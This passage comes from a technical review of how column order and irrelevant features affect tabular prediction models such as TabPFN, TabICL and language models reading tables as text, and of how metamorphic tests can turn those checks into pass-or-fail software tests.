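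The share of predictions that stay the same after a reordering is a cleaner measure, because it compares predictions for the same rows. It averaged 98.2 percent for both TabPFN v2 and TabICL v2, so about one prediction in 55 changed. TabPFN's figure was 90.4 percent on the printing dataset and 78.0 percent on the least stable one. That least stable dataset has six classes, and TabPFN's accuracy on it was only 21.6 percent, so many of its predictions were probably near-ties that a tiny difference could change. Liu and colleagues also avoided the problem when they measured changes in TabPFN's regression error, because they kept the test rows fixed in each comparison.

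Developers often reduce the effect of column order by averaging predictions over several orders. If the deviations from different random orders are independent, averaging over 16 of them cuts the typical deviation to a quarter. Exact invariance would require averaging over every possible order, and ten columns have 3,628,800 orders.

### Removing the positional parts

Biloš and colleagues also edited the trained models. In TabPFN v2, the position vector comes from a matrix of learned weights plus a learned constant. Setting the matrix to zero left average accuracy at 85.4 percent and shifted predictions by at most 0.001. Removing the constant as well cut accuracy to 33.8 percent. The constant is the same for every column, so it carries no information about order, but the rest of the network had come to depend on it.

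The pairing of columns and the preprocessing are the more likely reasons that reordering changes predictions. The matrix can't be the main reason, since it barely affects them. If the columns arrive in the order A, B, C, D, one token holds A and B and the other holds C and D. If they arrive in the order A, C, B, D, one token holds A and C and the other holds B and D.

With the edit, TabPFN's predictions should stay the same when whole pairs of columns are reordered, but they can still change when columns are paired differently. A random reordering of ten columns has a 1 in 945 chance of keeping all five pairs together. In checks on synthetic data, the edited model passed if its predictions differed by no more than 0.005. It passed only six of nine checks even when the pairs were kept together, and none of the nine when the columns were reordered arbitrarily.

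According to Biloš and colleagues, removing RoPE from TabICL v2 makes the model invariant to circular shifts of the columns, such as moving the first column to the end, but not to other reorderings. The change lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Removing RoPE from TabICL v1 made the model invariant to any reordering of the columns, but average accuracy fell by 15.4 points, and it fell by more than 5 points on 27 of the 49 datasets.

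Most of that loss came from removing RoPE from a network that had been trained with it. When Biloš and colleagues trained TabICL v1 from scratch without RoPE, its accuracy was 82.1 percent, compared with 82.9 percent with RoPE. Mitra, which is invariant to feature order, averaged 86.0 percent, close to TabICL v2's 86.4 and slightly above TabPFN v2's 85.4. Mitra has about ten times as many parameters as TabPFN v2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, but it shows that an invariant model can be competitive.

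### A limit on what a row summary can represent

TabICL compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows. Biloš and colleagues proved a limit for any such summary that ignores which column each value came from. Consider a table with three yes-or-no columns in which the label equals the first column. There are eight possible rows, and a summary of this kind can distinguish them only by how many ones they contain:

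- 000 has label 0, and 111 has label 1. A classifier can get both right.
- 100, 010 and 001 share a summary, but their labels are 1, 0 and 0. The best available answer is 0, which is right for two of the three.
- 110, 101 and 011 also share a summary, with labels 1, 1 and 0. The best answer is 1, again right for two of the three.

The best possible accuracy is therefore 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, no matter how powerful the later layers are. In general, the limit is the fraction of rows that carry the most common label in their group. If the label still equals one column, the limit falls as the number of columns grows, to 69 percent with five columns and about 54 percent with 100. If the label is instead the exclusive-or of two columns out of three, the limit is again 75 percent.

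This limit does not apply to every permutation-invariant model. The summary in the proof stays the same even when the values in only one row are reordered, which is a much stronger condition than invariance to reordering every row in the same way.

A simple column-by-column vote has the first property without the second. For the query row 100, the method looks up the labelled rows that match it in each column. All the rows that match in the first column have label 1, as do half of those that match in the second and half of those that match in the third. The average vote for label 1 is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, so the method predicts 1. Reordering the columns in all rows only changes the order in which the three votes are added. The method gets all eight rows right, and it needs no position vectors because the labelled values in a column are enough to identify that column.

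On the exclusive-or, every column's vote is ½, so the single-column method can only guess. Voting on pairs of columns solves the problem, since all rows with the same values in the two informative columns share a label. Grouping columns in TabPFN v2 and TabICL v2 serves a similar purpose. A model could avoid favouring any order by making a token for every pair, but 100 columns would then need 4,950 tokens instead of 50. Stacking several layers can also combine columns, and Mitra does this without grouping.

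The problem in the proof can occur in real tables when columns have the same distribution. The balance-scale dataset has four features, the weight and distance on each side of a balance, and each takes five equally common values. Swapping the left and right values reverses which way the balance tips. Removing RoPE lowered TabICL v1's accuracy on this dataset from 98.7 to 49.3 percent. TabICL v2 kept its accuracy without RoPE because it still had column grouping. On a harder synthetic dataset with 12 columns, removing both RoPE and column grouping lowered TabICL v2's accuracy by 50 points, to no better than always choosing the most common class.

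### Tables written out as text

A language model receives a table as a sequence of words and numbers, so column order is part of the input. Liu and colleagues tested two such models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, on the same kind of ten-feature regression data as TabPFN. Their prompts described each row in sentences beginning "A data point has X0". GPT-4o-mini either received 10, 20 or 500 labelled examples in the prompt or was trained further (fine-tuned) on 4,000.

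They then shuffled the columns, reversed the order of the examples, or renamed the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable", changing one irrelevant aspect of the text at a time. For the fine-tuned model, they changed the row order with a new random seed. The table gives the size of the resulting change, up or down, in GPT-4o-mini's average error on normally distributed features.

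| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column order | 3.46% | 0.08% | 11.68% | 0.07% |
| Row order | 34.00% | 25.87% | 9.77% | 5.12% |
| Variable names | 26.06% | 28.00% | 29.47% | 2.19% |

With exponentially distributed features, renaming the variables changed the error by as much as 82 percent, and reordering the columns changed it by 1.4 to 10.5 percent. Renaming changed Llama-3-8B's error by at most 3 percent, but reordering changed it by 5.3 percent with 10 examples and 9.8 percent with 20. Reordering changed the average error of a random forest and an MLP by only about 0.01 percent each.

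Average error can hold steady while some predictions improve and others get worse, so the two smallest figures in the first row don't show that the predictions stayed the same. Liu and colleagues therefore compared how far each of the 1,000 test predictions moved after a change with how far it moved when they reran the same prompt. Reordering the columns moved GPT-4o-mini's predictions significantly more than rerunning the prompt did in every setting, including those where the average error hardly changed.

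Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order did not reliably reduce the effect of reversing them. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence saying this, the effect fell from 69 to 44 percent with exponentially distributed features and 10 examples, but grew from 2 to 6 percent with 500 examples.

Llama-3-8B's attention weights may explain why the order of the variables changes the predictions. The model gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, and likewise to the first and last variables within each example. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the columns, the extra attention went to whichever variables were now first and last. This pattern is consistent with the changes in the predictions but doesn't prove that attention caused them.

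The sizes of these effects may differ in current language models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B are several generations old, and they weren't good at this task. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average error on the normally distributed data was about 0.93, compared with 0.08 for linear regression and 1.53 for always predicting the mean. Each percentage comes from one dataset and one altered version of it, so the differences between settings could be partly due to chance.

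Newer systems that process tables as text still depend on column order. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to summarise table rows. Their program writes the cells in column order, and the model processes each cell using only the text before it, so later cells are processed with more of the row as context than earlier ones.

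They reduced each summary to 32 numbers and gave these to an ordinary tabular model as extra columns. Even if a tabular model is invariant to column order, adding such columns could make its predictions depend on the order of the original columns, because reordering those may change the added numbers.

There is good reason to accept that risk when a table has meaningful column names and text entries. On a benchmark of such tables, the summaries raised TabICL v2's accuracy from 70.5 to 81.0 percent. On a mostly numerical benchmark, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.3 percent. The names in Liu and colleagues' data meant nothing, so changing them should have had no effect, but renaming "blood pressure" to "X2" in a hospital table would remove information that a language model can use.

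### Choosing an order on purpose

If a network depends on column order, its designers can try to find an order that suits it. *DynaTab* (Habib, Doretto and Adjeroh, 2026) represents the columns as linked points and searches for an order that keeps strongly related columns close together. It then adds a learned vector for each position, scales each column by an importance score, and passes the result to a model designed for sequences. In versions that use attention, each column can draw only on itself and earlier columns.

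Habib and colleagues expect ordering the features to help most when a table is highly redundant. They estimate how many dimensions account for most of the variation and divide by the number of columns. They then subtract this ratio from 1 and treat the result as the probability that ordering will help. A table with 1,000 columns and about 50 such dimensions has a ratio of 0.05, so they put the probability at 0.95. The formula is a rule of thumb, since it doesn't depend on the label or on the model that will use the order.

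DynaTab had the best average rank on eight biological datasets with more than 1,000 columns and fewer than 1,000 rows, but a test across the leading models found no significant overall difference (p = 0.13). An MLP beat DynaTab on two of the eight, scoring 94.5 percent against 88.7 percent on one and 96.5 percent against 92.8 percent on the other. DynaTab ranked tenth and fourteenth on two groups of datasets with at most 100 columns.

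Habib and colleagues also ran DynaTab with the columns in their original order and in random order, and the learned order gave better results than either. This is evidence that column order matters to DynaTab, which is designed to be order-sensitive through its positions and one-way attention. The result doesn't show that the same order would help another kind of model.

Habib, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *GOTabPFN*, use ordering for a different purpose, which is to shrink tables that are too wide for TabPFN-2.5, a model designed for up to about 2,000 features. Their method has three main steps:

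1. Arrange the columns so that related ones are neighbours.
2. Cut the ordered list into segments and replace each segment with a single number per row, its first principal component. This is the weighted sum that preserves as much of the columns' variance as possible.
3. Give the resulting smaller table to TabPFN-2.5, without changing its weights.

The order matters here because it determines which columns share a segment. Suppose each segment holds 20 columns with equal variance. The first principal component preserves (1 + 19 × 0.95)/20, or about 95 percent, of the variance if every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.95, but only 5 percent if the columns are independent. Preserving variance doesn't guarantee preserving information about the label, since a segment of correlated but irrelevant columns compresses just as well.

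The published formula for the ordering step in the GOTabPFN paper has a problem: it tends to place dissimilar columns close together. For each pair of columns, the formula multiplies the distance between their positions by a weight, and the best order is the one with the smallest sum over all pairs. A large weight therefore pulls two columns together, but the paper defines the weight as dissimilarity, for example 1 minus the absolute correlation.

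Suppose columns A and B are near-copies with a weight of 0.05 between them, and an unrelated column C has a weight of 1 to each. The order A, B, C has a total of 0.05 + 1 + 2 = 3.05, while A, C, B has a total of 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the lower total comes from putting the unrelated column between the copies. The algorithm first brings related columns together by moving repeatedly to the most similar column not yet placed. It then swaps neighbours whenever this lowers the total, which could separate some related columns again unless the software uses similarity as the weight.

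An MLP is a useful control for claims about ordering because its average accuracy over seeds is the same for every column order. A chosen order can help only a model that uses position or neighbours. In Ivan's experiment on CIFAR-10, the natural pixel order raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 31.6 points but did not improve the MLP's. If an MLP also improves when given the output of an ordering method, the gain must come from something else the method does, such as rescaling or combining columns. For GOTabPFN, the matching control is to cut a randomly ordered list into the same number of segments and compress those instead.

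## How can such a check be made into a pass-or-fail test?

The experiments on column order measured how much predictions changed, but a developer who maintains a classifier needs a simpler check that runs after every code change and reports a pass or a failure. Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with the correct output. This is rarely possible for a classifier, because nobody knows which label a correctly written program would give a new row. Knowing the row's true label isn't enough, since a correctly written program with 90 percent accuracy still mislabels one row in ten.

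Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids the problem by comparing a program's outputs with each other. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that computes the standard deviation of a list of numbers. The right answer for a long list may be unknown, but reordering the list must leave the answer unchanged, and doubling every number must double it. Each of these rules is a metamorphic relation. If a rule is certain, violating it proves that the program has a fault, but satisfying it doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a program that always returned 0 would satisfy both rules.

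*Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) sets out the relations that machine learning programs should satisfy. Hasan (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software*, lists that paper's six types of change: reordering the data, reversing it, adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, removing data and adding data. Xie and colleagues then wrote 11 relations for classifiers and worked out which ones a given algorithm must satisfy. By January 2019, metamorphic testing was the most popular technique in the 37 papers that Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) reviewed in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*.

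### Three relations about features

Three of the 11 relations concern features, which Xie and colleagues call attributes. Suppose a classifier gives a certain test row the label A. After each of these changes and a new round of training, the label should still be A:

- **Permuting attributes:** put the columns of the training rows and the test row in the same new order.
- **Adding an uninformative attribute:** add a column that is equally associated with every class.
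- **Adding an informative attribute:** add a column that is strongly associated with class A and equally associated with all the other classes.

Xie and colleagues call a relation a necessary property if the algorithm's mathematics guarantees it, so a violation must come from a bug. Other relations are only what users expect, and a violation may result from how the method works.

Nearest-neighbour classification must satisfy the first relation, because the distance between two rows is a sum over columns and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Naive Bayes must satisfy it too, because it scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency by the probability of each feature value within that class, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter either.

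Xie and colleagues proved the second relation only for a column with the same value in every row. Such a column adds zero to every distance and multiplies every naive Bayes score by the same factor. A column of random noise is also irrelevant, but it can change a correct program's answer. For example, if the nearest row of class A is at a squared distance of 1.0 and the nearest row of class B is at 1.2, noise that adds 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second makes the class B row nearest.

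In their proof that naive Bayes satisfies the third relation, Xie and colleagues give each class its own value in the new column and give the test row class A's value. The score for A then hardly changes, while the scores for the other classes fall almost to zero. Nearest-neighbour classification with a single neighbour must also satisfy the relation, because the class A rows stay at the same distance from the test row while all other rows move farther away.

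This guarantee does not hold with more neighbours. Suppose the five nearest rows have the labels A, A, B, C and D, so A wins. If the new column is 0 for A, 1 for B and 10 for C and D, the C and D rows are no longer among the five nearest. If two B rows replace them, B wins by three votes to two.

The same reasoning extends to an MLP, which Xie and colleagues did not study:

| Change | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes | MLP |
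|---|---|---|---|
| Permute columns | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary if the starting weights move with the columns |
| Add a constant column | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary if the constant is 0 and the other starting weights stay the same |
| Add a column of random noise | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Add an informative column | Necessary with one neighbour, otherwise expected | Necessary | Expected |

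A column of zeros contributes nothing to an MLP's weighted sums, and the gradient for its weights is also zero, so the rest of the network should train exactly as before. A column of any other constant acts as an extra adjustable threshold and can change how the network trains.

For pretrained models, a violation often reflects a known property of the design. TabPFN's sensitivity to column order, for example, comes from its architecture and preprocessing, so debugging would not fix it. Xie and colleagues also include a relation for permuting the class labels, and Biloš and colleagues found that none of the classifiers in the three model families they studied satisfies it by construction. They restored it by running a model once per class, each time to separate that class from all the others.

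### How many planted faults do the relations find?

Researchers measure how well such relations detect bugs by deliberately adding bugs to a program. A tool makes one small change to the source code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the tester checks whether the altered program violates a necessary relation.

Xie and colleagues tested two classifiers this way from Weka, an open-source machine learning package, using 300 random inputs. Their relations exposed 19 of 24 faults in the nearest-neighbour program and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. In the nearest-neighbour program, permuting columns exposed 4 faults, adding an uninformative column exposed 6, and adding an informative column exposed 12. Together these three relations exposed 13 of the 24 faults, because some faults violated more than one relation.

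One fault made each column's squared difference overwrite the running total instead of adding to it, so the distance depended only on the last column. Reordering the columns or adding one at the end exposed the fault. An accuracy test might have missed it, because the faulty program's error rate was only 1.55 percent on data with a strong signal, compared with 0.06 percent for the correct program. Five faulty versions of naive Bayes matched the correct program's error rate of 0.07 percent.

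The unaltered naive Bayes program also violated the relation for uninformative columns. Weka adds one to the count of every class, so with eight training rows and six possible classes, a class with no rows gets a probability of 1/14. Xie and colleagues counted this as a defect. But adding one is a standard precaution against zero probabilities, so the violation may be due more to how they defined the algorithm than to a fault in Weka's code.

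Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, applied the same 11 relations to 709 faults in Weka's nearest-neighbour program and exposed 105 of them, or 14.8 percent, compared with 79 percent in the earlier, smaller study. They suspect that the earlier faults were unrepresentative. However, in samples of 100 faults from each of their two fault-planting tools, the relations exposed 43.6 and 35.1 percent, which is too far above 14.8 percent to be explained by chance. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but even at the higher rates, more than half of the faults went undetected.

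### A support vector machine and a residual network

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, tested two image classifiers, one of which was a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits. It uses the pixels only through a kernel, a measure of similarity between two images that sums over pixels, so permuting the pixels can't change its output. They therefore required its scores before and after the permutation to match to within 0.000001.

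Permuting the pixels exposed all 12 planted faults, but these were the same six faults planted in each of two kernels. The result is also weaker evidence than it sounds because all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column, a kind of fault that moving the columns naturally exposes.

The other classifier was a residual network, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Dwarakanath and colleagues reordered the red, green and blue channels, or rotated and transposed every image, and then retrained the network. They did not shuffle the pixels, because that would destroy the local patterns the network depends on. They also rescaled the test images without retraining, which should have no effect because the program standardises each image first. Together these relations exposed eight of 16 faults. The relations missed all four faults that changed the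 network's architecture, probably because the altered network still worked and treated the channels alike.

Dwarakanath and colleagues could not compare results exactly, because retraining with reordered channels produced a slightly different network. This happened even though they fixed the random seed and avoided graphics processors, whose results varied even with a fixed seed. They therefore recorded the test loss throughout training and reported a fault if its standard deviation across the reordered versions ever exceeded 9. For the correct program, the standard deviation stayed below 5 on every dataset and architecture they tried.

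Any threshold between 5 and 9 would have exposed the same number of faults, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 9. That choice might otherwise look suspicious, because the smallest deviation that counted as a fault was 9.1.

### Allowing for random training

When training is random, the tester has to know how much results vary when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points from seed to seed. The tester trains it 10 times on the original table and 10 times on the altered one, with different seeds, and compares the averages. If the alteration has no effect, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

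0.5 · √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.22 points

About 95 percent of chance differences then lie within 1.96 × 0.22 ≈ 0.44 points of zero, so the tester can't tell a smaller difference from chance. With one run per condition, this limit would be 1.4 points, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 190 runs per condition. If the tester has to estimate the standard deviation of 0.5 from the same 20 runs, the limit rises from 0.44 to about 0.47.

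A difference below 0.44 points does not show that the alteration is harmless. The check would miss a real effect of 0.44 points about half the time, and with fewer runs it would also miss larger effects. If the test passes whenever it finds no significant difference, testers can therefore make it easier to pass by doing fewer runs.

A better test requires evidence that the effect is small. Suppose the tester will accept a change of up to 0.5 points in either direction. The network passes only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing a network with a larger effect to at most 5 percent. With 10 runs per condition, the interval extends 0.37 points on either side of the measured difference, so that difference must be less than 0.13 points in either direction. A network that the alteration doesn't affect would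 then pass only about 44 percent of the time. This rises to 87 percent with 20 runs per condition and more than 99 percent with 40.

### An exact test for an MLP

For column order, the tester can remove the randomness altogether. As the previous section showed, an MLP's output stays the same if its first-layer weights move with the columns. This gives a test that needs only two runs:

1. Create the network and save its starting weights.
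2. Train it on the original table, and save the order of the rows and any other random choices.
3. Reorder the columns of the training and test rows, and reorder the columns of the first-layer starting weights in the same way. Leave the later layers unchanged.
4. Train again with the same row order and random choices, and compare the predictions.

The predictions may differ only by rounding error. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In the common 64-bit format, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training can magnify such differences over thousands of steps, so the tester should compare the predictions before training and after the first few steps. At those points, a tolerance of one part in a million is more than enough for 64-bit numbers.

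This test can expose mistakes that comparing average accuracy would miss, such as code that treats the third column as a category whatever it contains, or that rescales each column using another column's mean. Moving the first-layer weights for red, green and blue along with the channels could have allowed a similar test of the residual network, with a threshold close to rounding error instead of 9.

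The tester can run a pretrained model twice on the same table. If the two outputs match, any larger difference after a reordering comes from the order.

### Why the spread grows with the number of orders

Studies of column order often report the gap between the best and worst result. This gap grows with the number of orders tried even if order has no effect, because more attempts give chance more opportunities to produce an extreme value. With normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the expected gaps are:

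| Orders tried | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 points |
| 5 | 1.16 points |
| 10 | 1.54 points |
| 20 | 1.87 points |
| 100 | 2.51 points |

A rule such as "fail if the gap exceeds 1.5 points" would usually pass a network tested on five orders and usually fail the same network tested on 100. The standard deviation across orders doesn't have this problem, because testing more orders only makes the estimate more precise. A tester who prefers the gap can compare it with the gap across the same number of seeds while keeping the columns in one fixed order.

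Testing each order separately has the same problem. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Limiting the chance to 0.25 percent per comparison brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent.

### Setting the tolerance in advance

For an exact relation, the tolerance only has to cover rounding differences, which depend on the software. Biloš and colleagues measured average changes of up to 0.3 percent in Mitra's predicted probabilities after reordering, so a model that is invariant by design would have failed a test with a limit of 0.000001. The tester can find a suitable limit by measuring rounding differences on a version of the program known to be correct. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes an earlier proposal by Murphy and colleagues to write this limit into the test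 as a function that checks whether two outputs are close enough.

For other relations, the tolerance should be the largest change that would not matter in use, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Another of Biloš and colleagues' experiments shows why. They padded tables with noise and reported the change in accuracy with a 95 percent confidence interval:

| Model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
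|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | −1.5 points | −2.4 to −0.7 |
| TabICL v2 | −0.6 points | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| Mitra | −0.5 points | −1.3 to +0.2 |

The verdict depends on the tolerance, so someone who set the tolerance after seeing the results could choose the verdict. With a tolerance of 2 points, TabICL v2 and Mitra pass, and the result for TabPFN v2 is inconclusive because its interval crosses the limit. With a tolerance of 1 point, all three results are inconclusive. With 0.5 points, TabPFN v2 fails and the other two remain inconclusive.

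The tester also needs to choose the number of column orders, seeds and test rows beforehand, along with the measure to compare. A test of column order should set limits on both the share of rows whose predicted label changes and the change in average accuracy.

### Recent tests of clinical and satellite models

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, set their tolerances in advance. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a small MLP on records of 303 heart patients, then altered the 61 test records without retraining. A model failed on a patient if increasing age, blood pressure, cholesterol or ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace) lowered the predicted risk by more than 0.01. It also failed if swapping the patient's sex changed the prediction by 0.05 or more.

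The MLP failed on 28 to 77 percent of patients, depending on the relation, although its ROC-AUC was 0.849. The logistic regression had a negative weight for cholesterol, so raising cholesterol lowered every patient's predicted risk. It failed on only 80 percent of patients because the drop for the rest was within the tolerance of 0.01.

These failures may not mean that the models learned false medical relationships. Sex is informative about heart disease, so an accurate model may violate the last relation. The labels may also be reversed. In the original dataset, 139 of the 303 patients (46 percent) had heart disease, but the study reports 54.5 percent. A widely copied version of the data uses 1 for patients without the disease, so a model trained on it would predict the absence of disease instead of the risk. This would explain why so many of the relations appeared reversed, and it would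 mean that the test had detected a labelling error, which its designers did not intend.

Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of blood pressure in the training and test data. ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.007. The failure rate for the blood pressure relation fell to zero from between 31 and 67 percent, but only because a filter for impossible values had rejected all 61 altered records, leaving none to test. The relation therefore did not detect the fault, which a simple check for negative blood pressure would have found.

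A test with only two outcomes could easily record such a case as a pass. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) separates passes and failures from skipped tests, inputs outside a relation's valid range, numerical tolerance problems and inconclusive results. It also stores each relation with its threshold, exclusions and the rule for reaching a verdict.

Repairing a model until it passes can make the test uninformative. *From Principles to Practice*, a study of a neural network for satellite images, checked four relations on 5,000 pairs of inputs each. The network had strong overall accuracy but violated one relation, about a measure of vegetation, in 47.2 percent of pairs. Retraining on altered examples for two relations and adding a fixed correction to the output for the vegetation relation cut the overall violation rate from 24.1 to 3.8 percent. The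 correction forces the output to obey the vegetation relation, so passing that check is no longer evidence of what the network learned.

Relations that require the output to stay the same also need counterparts that require it to change. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs the two because a model that repeats a memorised answer will pass every test for unchanged output. For a classifier, the positive controls described earlier test for changed output. They also need a threshold fixed in advance, such as a minimum drop in accuracy.

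## What can these tests not show about a model's reliability?

A classifier that gives every row the same answer passes every test that requires its output to stay the same. Suppose 90 percent of the patients in a hospital table are healthy, and a classifier labels every patient healthy. Its accuracy is 90 percent, which may look acceptable, but it misses every sick patient. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5, no better than random guessing, because sick and healthy patients get the same score.

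A small drop in a model's score is weak evidence of robustness if the model was already close to guessing. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, pretrained a small open-source version of TabPFN v2 on 40,000 tables from the first TabPFN's generator. On 21 real classification datasets, the model averaged 72.6 percent accuracy but a ROC-AUC of only 0.576, so most of its accuracy probably came from predicting the most common class. Irrelevant features could have lowered its ROC-AUC by only 0.076 before it reached 0.5, the level of guessing.

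A model can also look robust because it responds weakly to everything. Suppose a regression model predicts almost perfectly and has a null-feature shift of 0.02. Moving each prediction halfway towards the average target cuts the shift to 0.01, so the altered model looks twice as robust. But the same change halves its response to the informative features and lowers its R² from about 1 to 0.75. The ratio of the null-feature shift to the informative-feature response stays the same, so it better measures how well a model separates irrelevant features from informative ones. A test of invariance should therefore report accuracy and the response to informative features alongside the shift.

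### How realistic are the irrelevant features?

Many of the tests described so far added independent columns of normal or uniform noise, which are fairly easy to filter out. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* found that feature selection methods agreed most when the extra columns were random noise, and least when they were products of real columns. Irrelevant features in real data can be harder to ignore than independent noise, even when they carry no more information about the label.

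Irrelevant features may be related to one another, which can make them more harmful. With 1,000 training rows and a signal strength of 2, adding 100 independent irrelevant features to the averaging classifier from the section on irrelevant features lowers its accuracy only from 97.7 to 97.6 percent, because their contributions to the score mostly cancel. If the 100 columns are instead copies of one irrelevant measurement, they all get the same small weight, which arises by chance, and their contributions add up. The variance they add to the score rises from 0.1 to an average of 10, and accuracy falls to about 89 percent on average.

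Skewed columns can cause large errors on a few rows. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.02 to an irrelevant column with a standard deviation of 1. If the column is normally distributed, it rarely moves the score by more than 0.06. But in a billing column with a few huge values, one patient might be 50 standard deviations above the mean, and the same weight would move that patient's score by 1.

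Columns with many categories make it easier to memorise the training labels. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) uses a synthetic dataset with 1,000 rows, 10 informative features and 50 irrelevant columns that have 500 categories each. If the categories are spread at random, each appears about twice in its column. A learner that memorised the more common label for each category in one of these columns would get about 76 percent of balanced training labels right. The best single threshold on a column of normally distributed noise would typically get only about 53 percent, and neither column would help predict the labels of new rows.

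How closely generated tables appear to resemble real ones depends on the measure. Bouadi and colleagues compared their generator with TabICL v2's, using four real datasets as references. The tables from their generator had more realistic correlations between columns, while those from TabICL v2's had more realistic distributions of values. Neither measure covers how the features relate to the label.

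The realism of synthetic tables affects what a model learns from them. Bouadi and colleagues varied the pretraining tables while keeping the network and training budget fixed. Adding skewed columns, missing values, noisy copies and similar irregularities raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.788 to 0.832 on the 21 real datasets, and from 0.741 to 0.813 on 31 others. Generating each table from a mixture of mechanisms helped about as much, and combining the two changes did slightly worse than either alone. These scores measure average performance on real tables, so they don't show which change, if any, helped the model ignore irrelevant features.

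### Features that predict only in the training data

Some features predict the label in the training data but become unreliable later. A hospital might send its sickest patients to one particular scanner, so that the scanner's number predicts disease until the hospital changes its routine. Bouadi and colleagues give a recipe for such features. With a label y of 1 or −1 and fresh noise e, the feature is

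x = λ·y + e in the labelled rows

x = s·ρ·λ·y + e in the rows to classify

The number λ sets the strength of the original link. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, weakens the link, and s, which is either 1 or −1, can reverse it.

Suppose a dataset has a stable feature, x1 = y + noise, and an unstable one, x2, with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. All the noise is standard normal. The best classifier for the training data uses the score x1 + 2·x2. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only x1.

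| Classifier | Rows like the training data | Link weakened | Link weakened and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 99% | 91% | 33% |

Adding irrelevant columns to this table would not distinguish the two classifiers, because both give those columns no weight. A classifier that follows the evidence in its training data ignores irrelevant features, which have no real link to the label there, but relies on the unstable feature because it has the strongest link. Doing well on a test with irrelevant features therefore doesn't show that a classifier will avoid relying on unstable ones.

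A learner cannot tell from the training rows that x2 will change. x1 could equally have changed, and then relying on x2 would have been the better choice. To choose correctly, the learner needs other information, such as data from several hospitals in which the stable link holds everywhere and the unstable one does not. A tester can build such a dataset, but has to decide in advance which links will change.

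Bouadi and colleagues also added unstable features to their pretraining tables, along with other kinds of shift. This raised the average ROC-AUC of a model pretrained with their simplest generator. With a more varied generator, it lowered the average from 0.832 to 0.819 on the 21 datasets and from 0.831 to 0.806 on the others. They point out that these benchmarks don't fully capture distribution shift, and expect the added shifts to help more on benchmarks that do.

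### Has the model met this kind of test before?

TabPFN v2's pretraining tables include irrelevant features, as Hollmann and colleagues had proposed after testing the first version. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it changes what the test measures, because a synthetic table with irrelevant columns is now the kind of table the model trained on.

A model may have learned to ignore only the kinds of irrelevant features that its pretraining program produces. A high score would then be weak evidence that it can ignore other kinds. This problem is different from memorising the answers, because the tester generates a new table whose labels the model has never received.

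A model's score on synthetic tables like those it was trained on can be a poor guide to development choices. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (Hog, Mallik and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 6,000 training runs of a simplified TabPFN v2, with the models scored on new tables from the pretraining generator and on real datasets. More computation improved both scores, but the best way to use it shifted towards larger networks for the synthetic tables and towards more pretraining data for the real ones. A developer who looked only at the synthetic score would therefore tend to build too large a network for real tables and train it on too little data.

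Hu and Ghelichi say they don't know how much of TabPFN's robustness comes from its pretraining tables, and they suggest pretraining comparable models on different kinds of synthetic data. A tester could, for example, pretrain three copies of a network on different tables: one on tables without irrelevant features, one on tables with independent noise, and one on tables with groups of related irrelevant columns. Testing each copy on all three kinds of table would show whether the one trained with independent noise had learned to ignore only that noise or the related groups as well.

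Existing experiments use parts of this design. Zhao and colleagues compared two architectures pretrained on identical tasks, and Bouadi and colleagues compared different pretraining tables for one architecture. Neither group tested whether a model that has learned to ignore one kind of irrelevant feature can also ignore another.

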